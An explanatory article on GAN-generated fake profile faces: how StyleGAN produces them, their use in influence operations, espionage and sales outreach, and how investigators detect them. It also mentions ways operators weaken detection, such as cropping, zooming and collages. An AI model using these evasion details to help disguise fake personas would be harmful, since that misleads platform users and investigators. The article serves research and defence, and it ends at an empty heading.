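# GAN-generated fake profile faces in influence operations and espionage

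## What is a GAN-generated face, and why put one on a fake profile?

A GAN-generated face is a realistic portrait of a person who does not exist. It comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that train against each other. One produces images, and the other learns to tell them from real photographs. Since 2019, operators of fake social media accounts have used these portraits as profile pictures for propaganda, espionage, spam and ordinary sales. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* describes synthetic profile photos as still prevalent, and as the earliest and most common use of AI in influence operations.

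An influence operation is an organised effort to sway public debate while hiding who is behind it. Its operators post as personas, also called sockpuppets, which are invented identities that each have a name, a face and some biography. A spy can also use a persona, usually to approach one particular person.

Coordinated inauthentic behavior is Meta's term, and its definition has changed over time. Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) applied it to groups of accounts and Pages that work together to mislead people about who they are. A later version added that the operators must mainly seek to manipulate public debate. Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, drops that condition and requires that false identities be central to the operation and that the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or look authentic. Under all of these definitions,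 the operation violates the policy because it deceives people, regardless of what the accounts post or what kind of picture they use.

### How a GAN learns

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method and compared it to a contest between counterfeiters and police, in which each side's progress forces the other to improve. The counterfeiter's part falls to the generator, *G*, which takes a list of random numbers *z* and turns it into an image *G(z)*. The discriminator, *D*, takes an image *x* and outputs a single number between 0 and 1: its estimate of the probability that *x* came from the training photographs. The two networks pull one quantity in opposite directions:

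$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term measures the discriminator's average success on real photographs and rises as *D* scores them closer to 1. The second measures the same for generated images and rises as *D* scores them closer to 0. Training adjusts *D* to increase the sum and *G* to reduce it.

In practice, the training program alternates between the discriminator and the generator. It feeds the discriminator a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones, then changes the discriminator's parameters slightly in the direction that raises *V*. Next, it draws fresh random numbers and changes the generator's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers *V*. Early in training, the generator's images are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. The second term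 of *V* then barely changes when the generator's parameters change, which gives almost no signal about how to improve them. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained *G* to maximise log *D(G(z))*, which leads to the same end point but gives a much stronger signal at the start.

That end point has an exact form. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

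where *p*<sub>data</sub> is the distribution of real images and *p*<sub>g</sub> that of generated ones. If the two distributions match, the fraction equals ½ everywhere and the discriminator can do no better than toss a coin. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity. Real ones stop short of it, which leaves room for flaws in the finished picture.

The discriminator is no longer needed once training ends. Making a new face requires only one pass through the generator, so it is fast and takes little computing power. The 2014 networks produced handwritten digits and small, crude pictures that would not have worked as profile photos.

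### StyleGAN, step by step

By 2017 a team at the chip maker NVIDIA could generate portraits of 1024×1024 pixels. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017) describes the method, which started training on 4×4-pixel images and gradually added layers for higher resolutions. A year later, in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) redesigned the generator and left the discriminator unchanged. Their design, known as StyleGAN, became famous through its use in fake profiles.

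A StyleGAN face begins as a vector *z* of 512 random numbers. A first network, the mapping network, passes them through eight layers to produce another 512 numbers, *w*. The random numbers follow a fixed distribution, which the faces in a training set do not fill evenly. If the set contains no long-haired men, for example, a generator working directly from *z* has to warp its arrangement of faces to leave out that combination, which entangles hair length with sex. The distribution of *w* is not fixed, so the mapping network can undo the warping, and separate features of the face come closer to varying separately.

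A second network, the synthesis network, makes the picture. Oddly, *w* is not its input. It starts from a block of numbers that is the same for every face, and works upward through 18 layers, two at each resolution from 4×4 to 1024×1024. The vector *w* enters from the side. At each layer a learned transformation turns it into a "style", meaning a scale *y*<sub>s</sub> and an offset *y*<sub>b</sub> for every feature map (one of the grids of intermediate values that the layer computes). The network first normalises each feature map *x*<sub>i</sub> to zero mean and unit variance, then applies the style:

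$$\text{AdaIN}(x_i, y) = y_{s,i}\,\frac{x_i - \mu(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)} + y_{b,i}$$

Each style controls only one layer because the normalising step removes the scale set by the previous layer. As a result, different layers control features of different sizes. Karras and colleagues showed this by copying some of one face's styles into another. Styles at 4×4 and 8×8 resolution carried over pose, face shape, general hair style and eyeglasses. Those at 16×16 and 32×32 carried over smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open, while those at the finest resolutions mainly changed the colours. The network also adds random noise at every layer, which determines details such as the exact placement of hairs that can vary without changing who the person seems to be.

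One setting remains, and it matters for anybody who wants a usable portrait. Unusual faces are rare in the training photographs, so the network draws them badly. The remedy is to pull each *w* toward the average, *w̄*:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w})$$

Setting ψ to 1 changes nothing, while setting it to 0 produces the same average face every time. Values in between give fewer flaws but less variety. Karras and colleagues used 0.7 for their sample images, and only in the coarser layers. In *Exposing GAN-Generated Profile Photos from Compact Embeddings*, Mundra, Aniano Porcile and colleagues used 0.5 for a set of test faces, which they describe as relatively free of artifacts while still varied in age, gender and ethnicity. The reduced variety matters little to someone who needs ordinary-looking faces for a hundred fake profiles.

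A year after the original StyleGAN, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) addressed two of its visible faults in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*. Most images contained blobs that looked like water droplets. The team traced these to the normalising step above and eliminated them by rescaling the network's weights instead. The second fault was that as a face turned, teeth or eyes could stay in place and then jump to a new position. Progressive growing caused this, so the revised version, StyleGAN2, dropped that training method. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, was 8.04 for the 2017 design, 4.40 for StyleGAN and 2.84 for StyleGAN2 on the same set of faces.

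### Why the eyes are always in the same place

That set of faces is Flickr-Faces-HQ, or FFHQ, and it explains the best-known peculiarity of StyleGAN portraits. Karras and colleagues collected 70,000 permissively licensed photographs from Flickr and paid online workers to remove statues, paintings and photos of photos. According to NVIDIA's dataset page, *Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ)*, the software library dlib located 68 landmarks on each face, and a script used them to rotate and crop every photograph into a standard frame.

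The 2017 paper gives the arithmetic for an earlier dataset, CelebA-HQ, and it shows how such a crop pins a face down. Let *x′* be the line from one eye to the other and *y′* the line from the middle of the mouth to the midpoint between the eyes. The side of the square crop is

$$s = \max(4.0\,|x'|,\; 3.6\,|y'|)$$

and its centre lies a tenth of *y′* below the midpoint between the eyes. For a face where the first term is the larger, the eyes therefore end up exactly a quarter of the picture's width apart, or 256 pixels out of 1,024, and slightly above the middle. If the head turns and the eyes draw closer together in the image, the distance from eyes to mouth takes over as the ruler. The frame also tilts with the head.

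Because the eyes are in the same place in every real photograph used to train the discriminator, it can easily reject a generated face with its eyes in a corner. Training therefore drives the generator to put the eyes where FFHQ has them. *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2024), a study of Twitter profile pictures, also attributes the near-perfect alignment of StyleGAN2 faces to the training set. When Mundra and colleagues averaged 400 StyleGAN2 faces, the eyes stayed almost perfectly sharp, whereas 400 real LinkedIn photos averaged into a featureless blur. Investigators use this consistent eye position to spot fake accounts.

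The alignment comes from the training photographs, not from GANs themselves. NVIDIA later published a recipe for an "unaligned" version of FFHQ that shifts the crop at random and keeps the head's original tilt.

### A new face at every refresh

Training StyleGAN took about a week on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors, but NVIDIA released its code and the trained networks, so nobody else had to repeat the work. Using them still took some skill until February 2019, when a software engineer named Phillip Wang put the face network on a website, thispersondoesnotexist.com. PetaPixel's *This Website Generates AI Portraits of People Who Don’t Exist* (2019) reported that month that the site showed a single face, and each refresh produced another from a new vector of 512 numbers. Wang said he was paying for the site himself to raise public awareness of the technology, and had picked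 faces because people respond to them most. The site began with the original StyleGAN and, according to Ricker and colleagues, moved to StyleGAN2 shortly after its release.

The site also raised awareness among people who would misuse the faces. In *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns*, the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), a unit of the Atlantic Council think tank that investigates online deception, describes the site as the period's preferred resource for making sockpuppet accounts more credible.

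Businesses sold synthetic faces too. According to its *FAQ*, Generated Photos photographed models in its own studio rather than relying on Flickr, trained GANs on tens of thousands of those pictures, and used further software to discard flawed results. Half-size images were free for personal use, but users had to credit the company, which made the images poorly suited to fake profiles. Paying customers could download images in bulk or retrieve them automatically through a monthly subscription, with allotments of up to 100,000 requests. The terms forbid impersonation and fraud, but a supplier may struggle to enforce them once a customer has downloaded an image.

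### What the operator gains, and what is missing

Before 2019, a fake profile that needed a human face generally had to use an existing picture, such as a stock photo or one taken from a real person's account. Reverse image search, which finds where else a picture appears online, can lead a suspicious reader to the original in seconds. A freshly generated face has no original to find. In January 2021, accounts with such faces flooded Instagram's location tag for Red Square before protests in support of the Russian opposition leader Alexey Navalny. DFRLab's *Inauthentic Instagram accounts with synthetic faces target Navalny protests* (2021) gave the lack of an original as the advantage over stolen photos. A generated face also belongs to no real person who might see their own picture under a stranger's name and complain.

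Generated faces are also easy to get. LAist's *AI-generated fake faces have become a hallmark of online influence operations* points out that downloading one is easier than stealing a photo. An operator who dislikes a face can refresh the page for another. The article quotes Ben Nimmo, then head of global threat intelligence at Meta, on the operators' apparent reasoning: "this is a better and better way to hide."

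But the protection lasts only as long as the picture stays unique. If the operator puts the same face on two accounts, a reverse image search can connect them, as with any other photo. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence either way, since many real people have a profile picture that appears nowhere else.

The website could not supply a second picture of the same person, because each refresh replaced the face with one generated from new random numbers. Real people accumulate photographs at different ages and from different angles, so a persona with only one portrait looks less convincing to anyone who scrolls down. Someone running StyleGAN at home could save a face's numbers and alter them, but the coarse styles that turn the head also affect face shape and eyeglasses, so a crude change of pose risks changing the person. By 2021, according to Technotrends' *AI-Generated Faces*, the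 commercial tool Generated Photos let users adjust age, head pose and expression, but the result was still a portrait rather than a picture with friends or on holiday.

The operator also could not choose a setting. (Diffusion models, which build an image from noise guided by a text prompt, do allow that choice.) Mundra and colleagues note that StyleGAN faces mostly appear from the neck up, while real profile photos tend to include the shoulders and upper body, and DFRLab found that the backgrounds and clothing were often incoherent. Some operators worked around the limit by hand. Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, found personas in one operation whose pictures combined likely GAN faces with photos stolen from elsewhere. It judged these collages harder to detect than a GAN face or a stolen photo alone, because an analyst must first suspect the image and then separate its parts.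 However, an analyst who isolates the stolen part can trace it to the original photo.

The face also doesn't give the profile a history. Old posts, contacts and a believable career all take separate work. *This salesperson does not exist* (Goldstein and DiResta, 2022) treats inventing a plausible history as a separate tactic from using a GAN photo. DFRLab used the word "lifeless" for the sockpuppet accounts that the website's faces were meant to support.

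## What did spies and influence operations do with these faces?

The earliest known case was one LinkedIn profile with 52 connections. Less than four years later, Meta was finding likely GAN faces in most of the influence operations it removed.

### Katie Jones

In March 2019, a month after thispersondoesnotexist.com opened, a LinkedIn user named Katie Jones began sending connection requests, mostly to people in the United States who worked on Russia. Her profile picture was a tightly cropped portrait of a woman with copper-coloured hair. She described herself as a Russia and Eurasia fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and listed degrees in Russian studies from the University of Michigan. CSIS told the Associated Press that nobody of that name worked there, and the university could find no such graduate (Satter 2019, *Spy used AI-generated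 face to connect with targets*).

Fifty-two people had accepted her connection requests, including a senior State Department official, a senator's aide and Paul Winfree, an economist then under consideration for a seat on the Federal Reserve's board. Satter spoke to about 40 of them, and many said they routinely accept invitations from people they don't recognise. Winfree said he accepted every request he got. Lionel Fatton, who teaches East Asian affairs in Geneva, remembered hesitating because he didn't know her, then deciding there was no harm in accepting. Each acceptance made the next one easier to get, since other users can take a connection as a kind of endorsement.

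Keir Giles, a Russia specialist at the London think tank Chatham House, was the first to flag the profile. He was already wary because he had recently been caught up in a separate espionage operation against critics of the Russian antivirus firm Kaspersky Lab. He said he doubted Jones because he should have heard of her if she had really worked on Russia at CSIS for years.

Satter also consulted experts about the face. Mario Klingemann, a German artist who had looked through tens of thousands of generated portraits, told him he was convinced it was fake. Hao Li, who directed a computer graphics laboratory at the University of Southern California, pointed to inconsistencies around the eyes, a glow around the hair and smudges on the left cheek. Both men were judging a single picture by eye, but they were confident, and the other experts Satter consulted agreed.

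Nobody has established who was behind the profile. The Associated Press called its creator a spy in the headline, and people who reviewed the account's activity found it typical of espionage on LinkedIn. One of them thought it looked state-run. But *The Role of Deepfakes in Malign Influence Campaigns* (Giles, Hartmann and Mustaffa, 2019), a study for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, states that the creator, purpose and effect all remain unknown. None of the contacts Satter interviewed admitted to receiving a direct message from Jones. The account also seems to have stopped sending requests before anyone suspected it, so its operator may have been interrupted or may already have finished.

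Giles and colleagues list several possible motives for the operator. The operator might have used Jones to gain people's trust and later send them malware, or used her credentials to get into events. The profile might have been a trial run or a joke. The operator might also have wanted to map who knows whom in Russia policy, which would not have required sending any messages. None of these motives fully explains Jones's contacts, who included a public relations specialist in Las Vegas and the Moscow director of an American refrigeration company.

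A LinkedIn contact can lead to serious espionage. In May 2019 a US court sentenced Kevin Mallory, a retired CIA officer, to 20 years in prison for passing secrets to Beijing. A Chinese agent posing as a recruiter had first approached him on the site. In the Jones case, the only publicly known result is that people accepted the profile's invitations.

### Operation Fake Face Swarm

The first large deployment of these faces came to light on 20 December 2019, when Facebook removed 610 Facebook accounts, 89 Pages, 156 Groups and 72 Instagram accounts that promoted The BL (short for "The Beauty of Life"), a US-based media company. Its Pages and Groups posted memes and news about American politics, largely in support of President Trump. Gleicher (2019), Facebook's head of security policy, announced the removal in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Georgia, Vietnam and the US*. He linked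 the network to Epoch Media Group, the company behind the newspaper *The Epoch Times*, and to people in Vietnam working on its behalf.

According to KVIA's *Now fake Facebook accounts are using fake faces*, Epoch's publisher denied the link, saying that a former employee had founded The BL and that the two companies were unaffiliated. Facebook replied that executives of The BL had been active administrators of Epoch's Pages as recently as that morning.

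About 55 million accounts followed at least one of the network's Pages. The vast majority were outside the United States, and Facebook did not say how many were real. The network also spent a little under $9.5 million on advertising, but that total covers all the accounts Facebook removed, authentic ones as well as fake personas.

Graphika and DFRLab examined part of the network before the takedown and named it Operation Fake Face Swarm. DFRLab (2019) reported dozens of fake accounts with AI-generated pictures and called this the first large-scale use known to the researchers. Wired's *Facebook Removes Accounts With AI-Generated Profile Photos* (2019), drawing on the same joint investigation, reports 18 images. The researchers had only a subset of the network, so neither number can be used to calculate a share of the whole. Other fake accounts used pictures taken from elsewhere online, sometimes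 showing a person whose sex didn't match the account's name. The researchers could not tell whether the operators had downloaded the synthetic faces from a public website or generated their own.

The fake accounts administered Groups with names like "America Needs President Trump", added to their membership, liked posts and shared links to The BL. In some Groups every administrator was fake. A face makes a fake administrator more convincing to real members who may glance at who runs the Group, but most of the operation's work didn't involve the faces. The operators created some accounts in batches a few minutes apart and used a scheduling tool called Postcron to post automatically.

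Facebook's automated systems look for such habits. In The New York Times' *Facebook Discovers Fakes That Show Evolution of Disinformation* (2019), Gleicher said that this was the first systematic use of AI-generated profile photos the company had seen, and that the photos had not made the fakes harder for those systems to detect. Ben Nimmo, who ran investigations at Graphika before moving to Meta, similarly said that the operators of a fake network have much more to hide than its profile pictures.

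Still, detection took time. Facebook had begun investigating The BL in July, and the fact-checking sites Snopes and Lead Stories had written about the artificial faces before the company acted. Snopes had criticised Facebook for inaction only a week earlier. The faces may even have hurt the operation by giving outside reporters something to write about.

### The practice spreads, 2020 to 2022

In the summer of 2020, Graphika found AI-generated profile pictures on accounts belonging to Spamouflage Dragon, a pro-Chinese spam network it had followed since 2019. Some of the network's YouTube and Twitter accounts used the pictures while posting clumsy English-language videos criticizing American policy. The faces were new for this network, but Graphika saw no apparent engagement from authentic users.

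A second Chinese operation, which public reporting does not connect to the first, had more success. In September 2020 Facebook removed 155 accounts, 11 Pages, 9 Groups and 6 Instagram accounts, which Gleicher (2020), in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, traced to individuals in Fujian province. He told reporters that the company had so far found no evidence of a link to the Chinese government, according to Axios' *Facebook takes down Chinese campaign aimed at U.S. election* (2020). The network posted mainly about the Philippines and the South China Sea, and praised the Chinese navy. It spent about $60 on advertising, but could use the same kind of portrait as The BL, which had millions to spend.

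Graphika suspected that 12 profile pictures in the network were synthetic, according to The Next Web's *Facebook removes Chinese network of fake accounts that used AI-generated faces* (2020). It also suspected that the operators had cropped some of the pictures or added stickers to disguise them, which would mean they knew the faces could be recognised.

*Operation Naval Gazing* (Nimmo, Eib and Ronzaud, 2020), Graphika's analysis of the takedown, shows that these personas contributed little to the network's reach. The operation began in late 2016, more than two years before StyleGAN faces were readily available. Its audience was concentrated in a few Pages and one Group. Two Pages about the Philippines had roughly 57,000 and 40,000 followers, and a Philippine Group had over 51,000 members. None of the accounts made many friends. Most of the fake American accounts, which posted for and against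 candidates in the 2020 presidential election, were too rudimentary to pass as real people. The only two members of their Group for the Democratic candidate Pete Buttigieg were accounts run by the operation.

On 22 December 2020 Facebook took down 663 Facebook accounts and 388 Instagram accounts from a network in Argentina. Hundreds of them had GAN portraits and others used stock photos, according to DFRLab's *Facebook removes inauthentic assets using AI-generated faces in Argentina* (2021). The accounts posed as residents of Buenos Aires and mainly tried to make Sergio Berni, the province's security minister, look popular. They liked and re-shared the same posts from his official Page at the same moment, and posted about hobbies, animals and cooking in between.

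Many of the accounts did very little else. Some had nothing on their timelines except a profile picture and a banner, so a visitor would see little besides the portrait. Nobody established who ran the accounts. Many of the Instagram accounts followed a Buenos Aires marketing firm that sold followers and engagement, but DFRLab could not connect the firm to Berni or to the other politicians the network favoured.

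Pro-Western operations used the tactic too. In August 2022 Meta and Twitter gave researchers data on a set of covert campaigns that promoted American interests in Central Asia and the Middle East and criticised Russia, China and Iran. Meta's share consisted of 39 Facebook accounts, 16 Pages, 2 Groups and 26 Instagram accounts. Some of the accounts had profile photos that were likely GAN-generated. Meta's *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022), published that November, linked the network to "individuals associated with the US military", a phrase that does not identify a unit or who gave the orders.

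*Unheard Voice* (2022), by Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, names no sponsor but describes the operations in detail. In the campaign aimed at Central Asia, the operators ran ten sham news outlets and invented people to administer them and post their articles in local groups. One persona had a doctored photo of a Puerto Rican actor, and another a picture stolen from a dating site. A persona in the Middle East campaign had one of the collages described earlier: a likely GAN face on a body from a 2012 blog post about business fashion, in front of a view of the University of Baghdad. The collage added the local setting that a StyleGAN portrait lacks, but Graphika thought the method too laborious for a large operation.

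Few people paid attention to the campaign. The average tweet in the data received 0.49 likes, and only 19% of the covert accounts and Pages had more than 1,000 followers. The two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data openly declared their connection to the US military. Two videos from the sham outlets did draw hundreds of thousands of views on Facebook, one about a reported ban on Russian war symbols in Kyrgyzstan and the other about an Uzbek farmer growing fruit in the desert. An invented administrator's face probably added little to the appeal of either video.

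### What Meta's two-thirds figure counts

Nimmo and Agranovich (2022), in *Recapping Our 2022 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements*, reported that more than two-thirds of the networks Meta disrupted in 2022 "featured accounts that likely had GAN-generated profile pictures". They described a rapid rise in the use of such pictures since 2019.

The two-thirds figure counts networks, so a network with a handful of likely GAN portraits counts the same as one with hundreds. For example, the two networks that Facebook removed in late 2020 would carry equal weight, although the Fujian operation had 12 suspected faces and the Argentine one had hundreds. The figure therefore does not measure what share of fake accounts had synthetic faces, or how common such faces are among ordinary users. It also covers only the operations that Meta found and removed between January and November. It does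 show that most of the operators Meta caught had tried the technique, which is unsurprising because it is free and quick.

### Synthetic salespeople

Businesses also used the faces in this way. Renée DiResta, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory who had studied Russian disinformation, received a sales message on LinkedIn from an account named Keenan Ramsey. Michigan Public (2022) reported that she would have ignored it, but details of the profile picture looked wrong to her, including the single earring. She and her colleague Josh Goldstein then searched for similar accounts.

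Goldstein and DiResta collected 1,003 LinkedIn profiles with GAN faces in the first study of such accounts' use for lead generation, the business of finding potential customers. The profiles belonged to more than 70 companies, according to Screenshot's *On LinkedIn, companies are leveraging deepfakes’ trustworthiness to boost sales*. The opening message came from the fake profile, and if the recipient showed interest, a real salesperson took over and tried to close the deal. A thin biography and a single portrait can be enough for a profile used in only one exchange.

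Goldstein and DiResta argue that the sellers had adopted methods familiar from covert propaganda. They found personas with plausible histories, GAN portraits and outside firms hired to manage the accounts, all of which researchers had already documented in political operations. A synthetic face and an unsolicited LinkedIn message therefore fit a software sales campaign as well as they fit Katie Jones. The 1,003 accounts are not a random sample of LinkedIn, so they cannot show which explanation is more likely for a given profile.

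### Did the faces help?

The platforms have said that GAN faces do not help operators evade their enforcement. Meta's reason is that it looks at a combination of behavioural signals. Gleicher said this about The BL in 2019, and Nimmo and Agranovich repeated it in 2022.

The cases above give that claim a good deal of support. In the US-linked campaigns, many accounts posted almost exclusively in the first second of a minute, and in two regions they did so at intervals of roughly 15 or 30 minutes. They were busiest during American business hours, when it was evening or night in Central Asia, where they supposedly lived. The Argentine accounts all liked the same posts at once. A more convincing profile picture would not have hidden these patterns. However, Meta's counts and its conclusions about what works cover only the networks it caught, so they leave out any operation careful enough to escape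 notice.

Operators probably used the faces to get past outside investigators rather than the platforms, as Nimmo and Agranovich suggest. Outside investigators don't have the platforms' internal data and often start with a reverse image search. A new GAN face gets past that search, but if an operator uses enough of them, their matching eye positions link the accounts.

The platforms' argument is also weakest where the espionage risk is greatest. It depends on patterns among many accounts, but Katie Jones was, as far as anyone knows, a single account that sent some invitations and then went quiet. A specialist exposed it because he knew his field well enough to notice someone unfamiliar in it. LinkedIn said it had removed thousands of fake accounts in the first three months of 2019, but the Jones account disappeared only after Satter contacted the company for comment.

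Researchers were late to study whether a synthetic face makes a target more willing to trust a profile. Mink, Luo and colleagues observed in *DeepPhish* (2022) that deepfake research had focused on detection, with little study of how people respond to a persona built with deepfakes. They studied this with 286 participants, using LinkedIn profiles that contained generated photos and text.

The evidence from real cases is anecdotal and does not separate the effect of the face from that of the rest of the profile. The contacts who accepted Katie Jones had also seen a job at a well-known think tank and, after the first few weeks, a list of respectable connections. Several were accepting everyone. Giles and colleagues argue that her contacts were already off guard because the site is built for meeting strangers, not because her profile was convincing. One US Army officer said he connected with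 her "because she was hot", so a stolen photograph would presumably have worked just as well on him.

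## How can a GAN face be recognised, and how common are they?

People who see one portrait at a time are about as accurate at telling StyleGAN faces from photographs as if they were guessing. Investigators have an advantage because they can compare many pictures and examine the accounts that use them.

### Judging one face at a time

In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, Nightingale and Farid (2022) used 400 StyleGAN2 faces and 400 real photographs matched for age, race, gender and general appearance. 315 paid participants each saw 128 faces, one at a time, and labelled them real or synthetic. They were right 48.2% of the time. A second group of 219 people, who first learned about common flaws in synthetic faces and got feedback after every answer, were right 59.0% of the time.

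A third group of 223 people rated how trustworthy the faces looked, from 1 to 7. Synthetic faces averaged 4.82 and real ones 4.48, according to Scientific American. Smiling does not explain the gap, since more of the real faces were smiling (65.5% against 58.8%). Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces* gives the researchers' tentative explanation that synthetic faces resemble the average face, which people tend to trust. The gap is a third of a point on a seven-point scale, and the faces had no name or profile attached, so it is weak evidence about whether someone would accept a connection request.

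Later experiments gave worse results. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) used the newer StyleGAN3 in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*. Untrained people of ordinary ability labelled only about 31% of the synthetic faces as synthetic. This was partly because they called most faces real, but even after the researchers corrected for that habit, they did worse than chance, so the synthetic faces looked more real to them than the photographs did. A separate group given about five minutes of training caught 51%, but their overall performance was still only at chance. Super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, caught 41% without training and 64% with it.

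Training can also make people too suspicious. Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, tested 184 people, about half of whom had a training session midway while the rest had a coffee break. The trained group's detection rate for GAN faces rose from 25% to 63%, while the untrained group's stayed at about 24%. Each half of the test contained only four GAN faces, so the size of the gain is uncertain. But the trained group's accuracy on real photographs fell from 78% to 63%. This drop matters more on a social network, where nearly every face is real and a user who doubts a third of them will mostly doubt real people.

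All of these experiments removed eye position as a cue, although investigators rely on it. The real photographs came wholly or partly from FFHQ, StyleGAN's training set, or were aligned in the same way, so real and synthetic faces had their eyes in the same place. Gray and colleagues also left out faces with hats or glasses, which StyleGAN often draws badly. Ben Nimmo of Meta, by contrast, told the American broadcaster NPR that after 200 or 300 generated profile pictures, "your eyeballs start to spot them." He didn't give an error rate, but said that to a trained investigator such a picture is one more sign that an account needs checking.

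### Flaws around the face

The face itself is usually the most convincing part of the picture. Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024), in *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*, assembled 1,420 Twitter accounts with GAN portraits and examined 604 of them closely. Their list of flaws, with some details from Rehman and colleagues, comes to this:

- Earrings blend into the ear or don't match each other, and the ear itself may have an irregular shape.
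- The frame of a pair of glasses melts into the skin, or its arm disappears into the hair.
- Hats look unreal or merge with the head or the background.
- Collars and necklaces don't hold together as objects.
- The background contains smears or surreal shapes.

Two annotators agreed that 60.1% of the pictures they examined had clear flaws. The share is probably lower among GAN profile pictures in general, because the researchers recognised these accounts as fake partly by such flaws. The 10,000 portraits the researchers obtained from Generated Photos had none of the common defects.

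A visual flaw doesn't prove a face is fake, since real people lose earrings and photograph themselves against strange backgrounds. Some operators pair names and faces carelessly, so the apparent gender or ethnicity doesn't fit the name. Yang and colleagues advise caution with this clue because it can be inaccurate and biased.

### Measuring the eyes

The eyes are more useful because StyleGAN puts them in nearly the same place every time. To check a set of suspicious accounts, an investigator overlays partly transparent copies of their portraits at the same size. If the portraits are unedited StyleGAN faces, the eyes line up and stay sharp while the hair and jaws blur.

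Editing a picture weakens the test. For the collage with the University of Baghdad in the background, the analysts had to crop the picture to centre the face before laying four random GAN faces over it. The eyes then matched almost exactly, but Graphika's *Portrait Mode* acknowledges that such editing lowers confidence in the result. Shifting, rotating and resizing a picture can make its two eyes coincide with any other two, so a match is weaker evidence the more the analyst has had to adjust the picture.

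Yang and colleagues turned the cue into a number, GANEyeDistance. Face-recognition software finds the centre of each eye and expresses its position as a fraction of the picture's width and height. *L* and *R* are the detected positions of the left and right eyes, and *L*<sub>GAN</sub> and *R*<sub>GAN</sub> are the expected ones, which the researchers averaged from the Generated Photos portraits:

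$$\mathcal{G} = \frac{\lVert L - L_{\text{GAN}}\rVert + \lVert R - R_{\text{GAN}}\rVert}{2\sqrt{2}}$$

The longest possible distance in a square with sides of 1 is √2, so dividing by 2√2 keeps the result between 0 and 1. If the software finds no face, or more than one, the score is 1.

Suppose, with positions chosen only for illustration, that the expected eyes are at (0.38, 0.48) and (0.62, 0.48), and the software finds them at (0.39, 0.49) and (0.63, 0.48). The left eye is off by about 0.014 and the right by 0.010:

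$$\mathcal{G} \approx \frac{0.014 + 0.010}{2.83} \approx 0.009$$

That is below the researchers' threshold of 0.02, so the picture counts as a candidate. On a Twitter profile picture 400 pixels wide, the threshold allows the eyes to be off by about 11 pixels on average. The threshold caught all the Generated Photos portraits and 99.4% of the GAN pictures from Twitter.

It also flags many real people. Among 254,275 randomly sampled Twitter profiles, 1,181 fell below the threshold. Two annotators checked each of these, and both rated 113 as at least likely to be synthetic, including 54 as highly likely. If the annotators were right, about 90% of the flags were false. Ricker and colleagues put this at 85.86%, apparently because they counted the 54 twice.

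Most of these false positives are coincidences. Of the roughly 84,000 sampled profiles with exactly one detectable face, a little over 1% had real photographs in which the eyes happened to be in the right place, and these outnumbered the GAN faces nine to one.

The measure also misses some fakes. In Ricker and colleagues' own, larger collection of Twitter pictures, it missed 440 that their detector had classified as generated. They checked these by hand and judged 303 to be definitely or very likely synthetic. Zooming in slightly while uploading a picture is enough to move the eyes out of position, and the researchers think some operators do this on purpose.

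### LinkedIn's detector and the base rate

A detector can use the layout of the whole picture instead of two points. Mundra and colleagues, a team from LinkedIn and the University of California, Berkeley, built one in 2023 that reduces each profile photo to 128 numbers. They first shrink the photo to 128×128 grey pixels, or 16,384 values. Principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data, then describes it as an average face *μ* plus a weighted sum of 128 component images *b*<sub>j</sub>:

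$$x \approx \mu + \sum_{j=1}^{128} \alpha_j b_j$$

The weights *α*<sub>j</sub> are the 128 numbers. The component images come only from StyleGAN faces, so they can rebuild another StyleGAN face fairly accurately but an ordinary photograph only poorly. Farid's *Photo forensics for AI-generated faces* shows that the errors on real photos are especially large around the eyes.

Using the size of that error alone to flag fakes caught 70.7% of StyleGAN faces, with the threshold set so that 1% of real photos were wrongly flagged (the false positive rate). A simple statistical classifier using the 128 weights caught 99.6% at the same false positive rate. A much larger general-purpose detector caught only 9.6% of StyleGAN3 faces while wrongly flagging 3.3% of real photos.

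The detector's main weakness is cropping. When the team trimmed up to 12 pixels at random from each edge of the 128-pixel images and retrained the detector on the cropped versions, it caught about 78% of the GAN faces. It also fails on faces from diffusion models, which aren't aligned the way StyleGAN's are.

A catch rate of 99.6% sounds almost perfect, but the result depends on how many GAN faces there are to find. Take a million profile pictures of which 0.05%, or 500, are synthetic, which is close to the share researchers later estimated for Twitter. The detector catches 498 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,500 real photos, which is 9,995 people:

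$$\frac{498}{498 + 9{,}995} \approx 4.7\%$$

A platform that suspended every flagged account would remove about 20 real users for every fake one. Mundra and colleagues warn of this imbalance and state that LinkedIn doesn't use the method to take action against members.

The same detector is much more useful on accounts that already look suspicious. If half the pictures in a batch are synthetic, about 99% of the pictures it flags will be synthetic. An investigator who starts with accounts that post the same links at the same moment is in roughly this position. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), a survey of research on online deception, similarly argues for combining evidence, because hundreds of fake accounts can be recognised by their similarities even if each one looks realistic on its own.

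### Two counts from 2023

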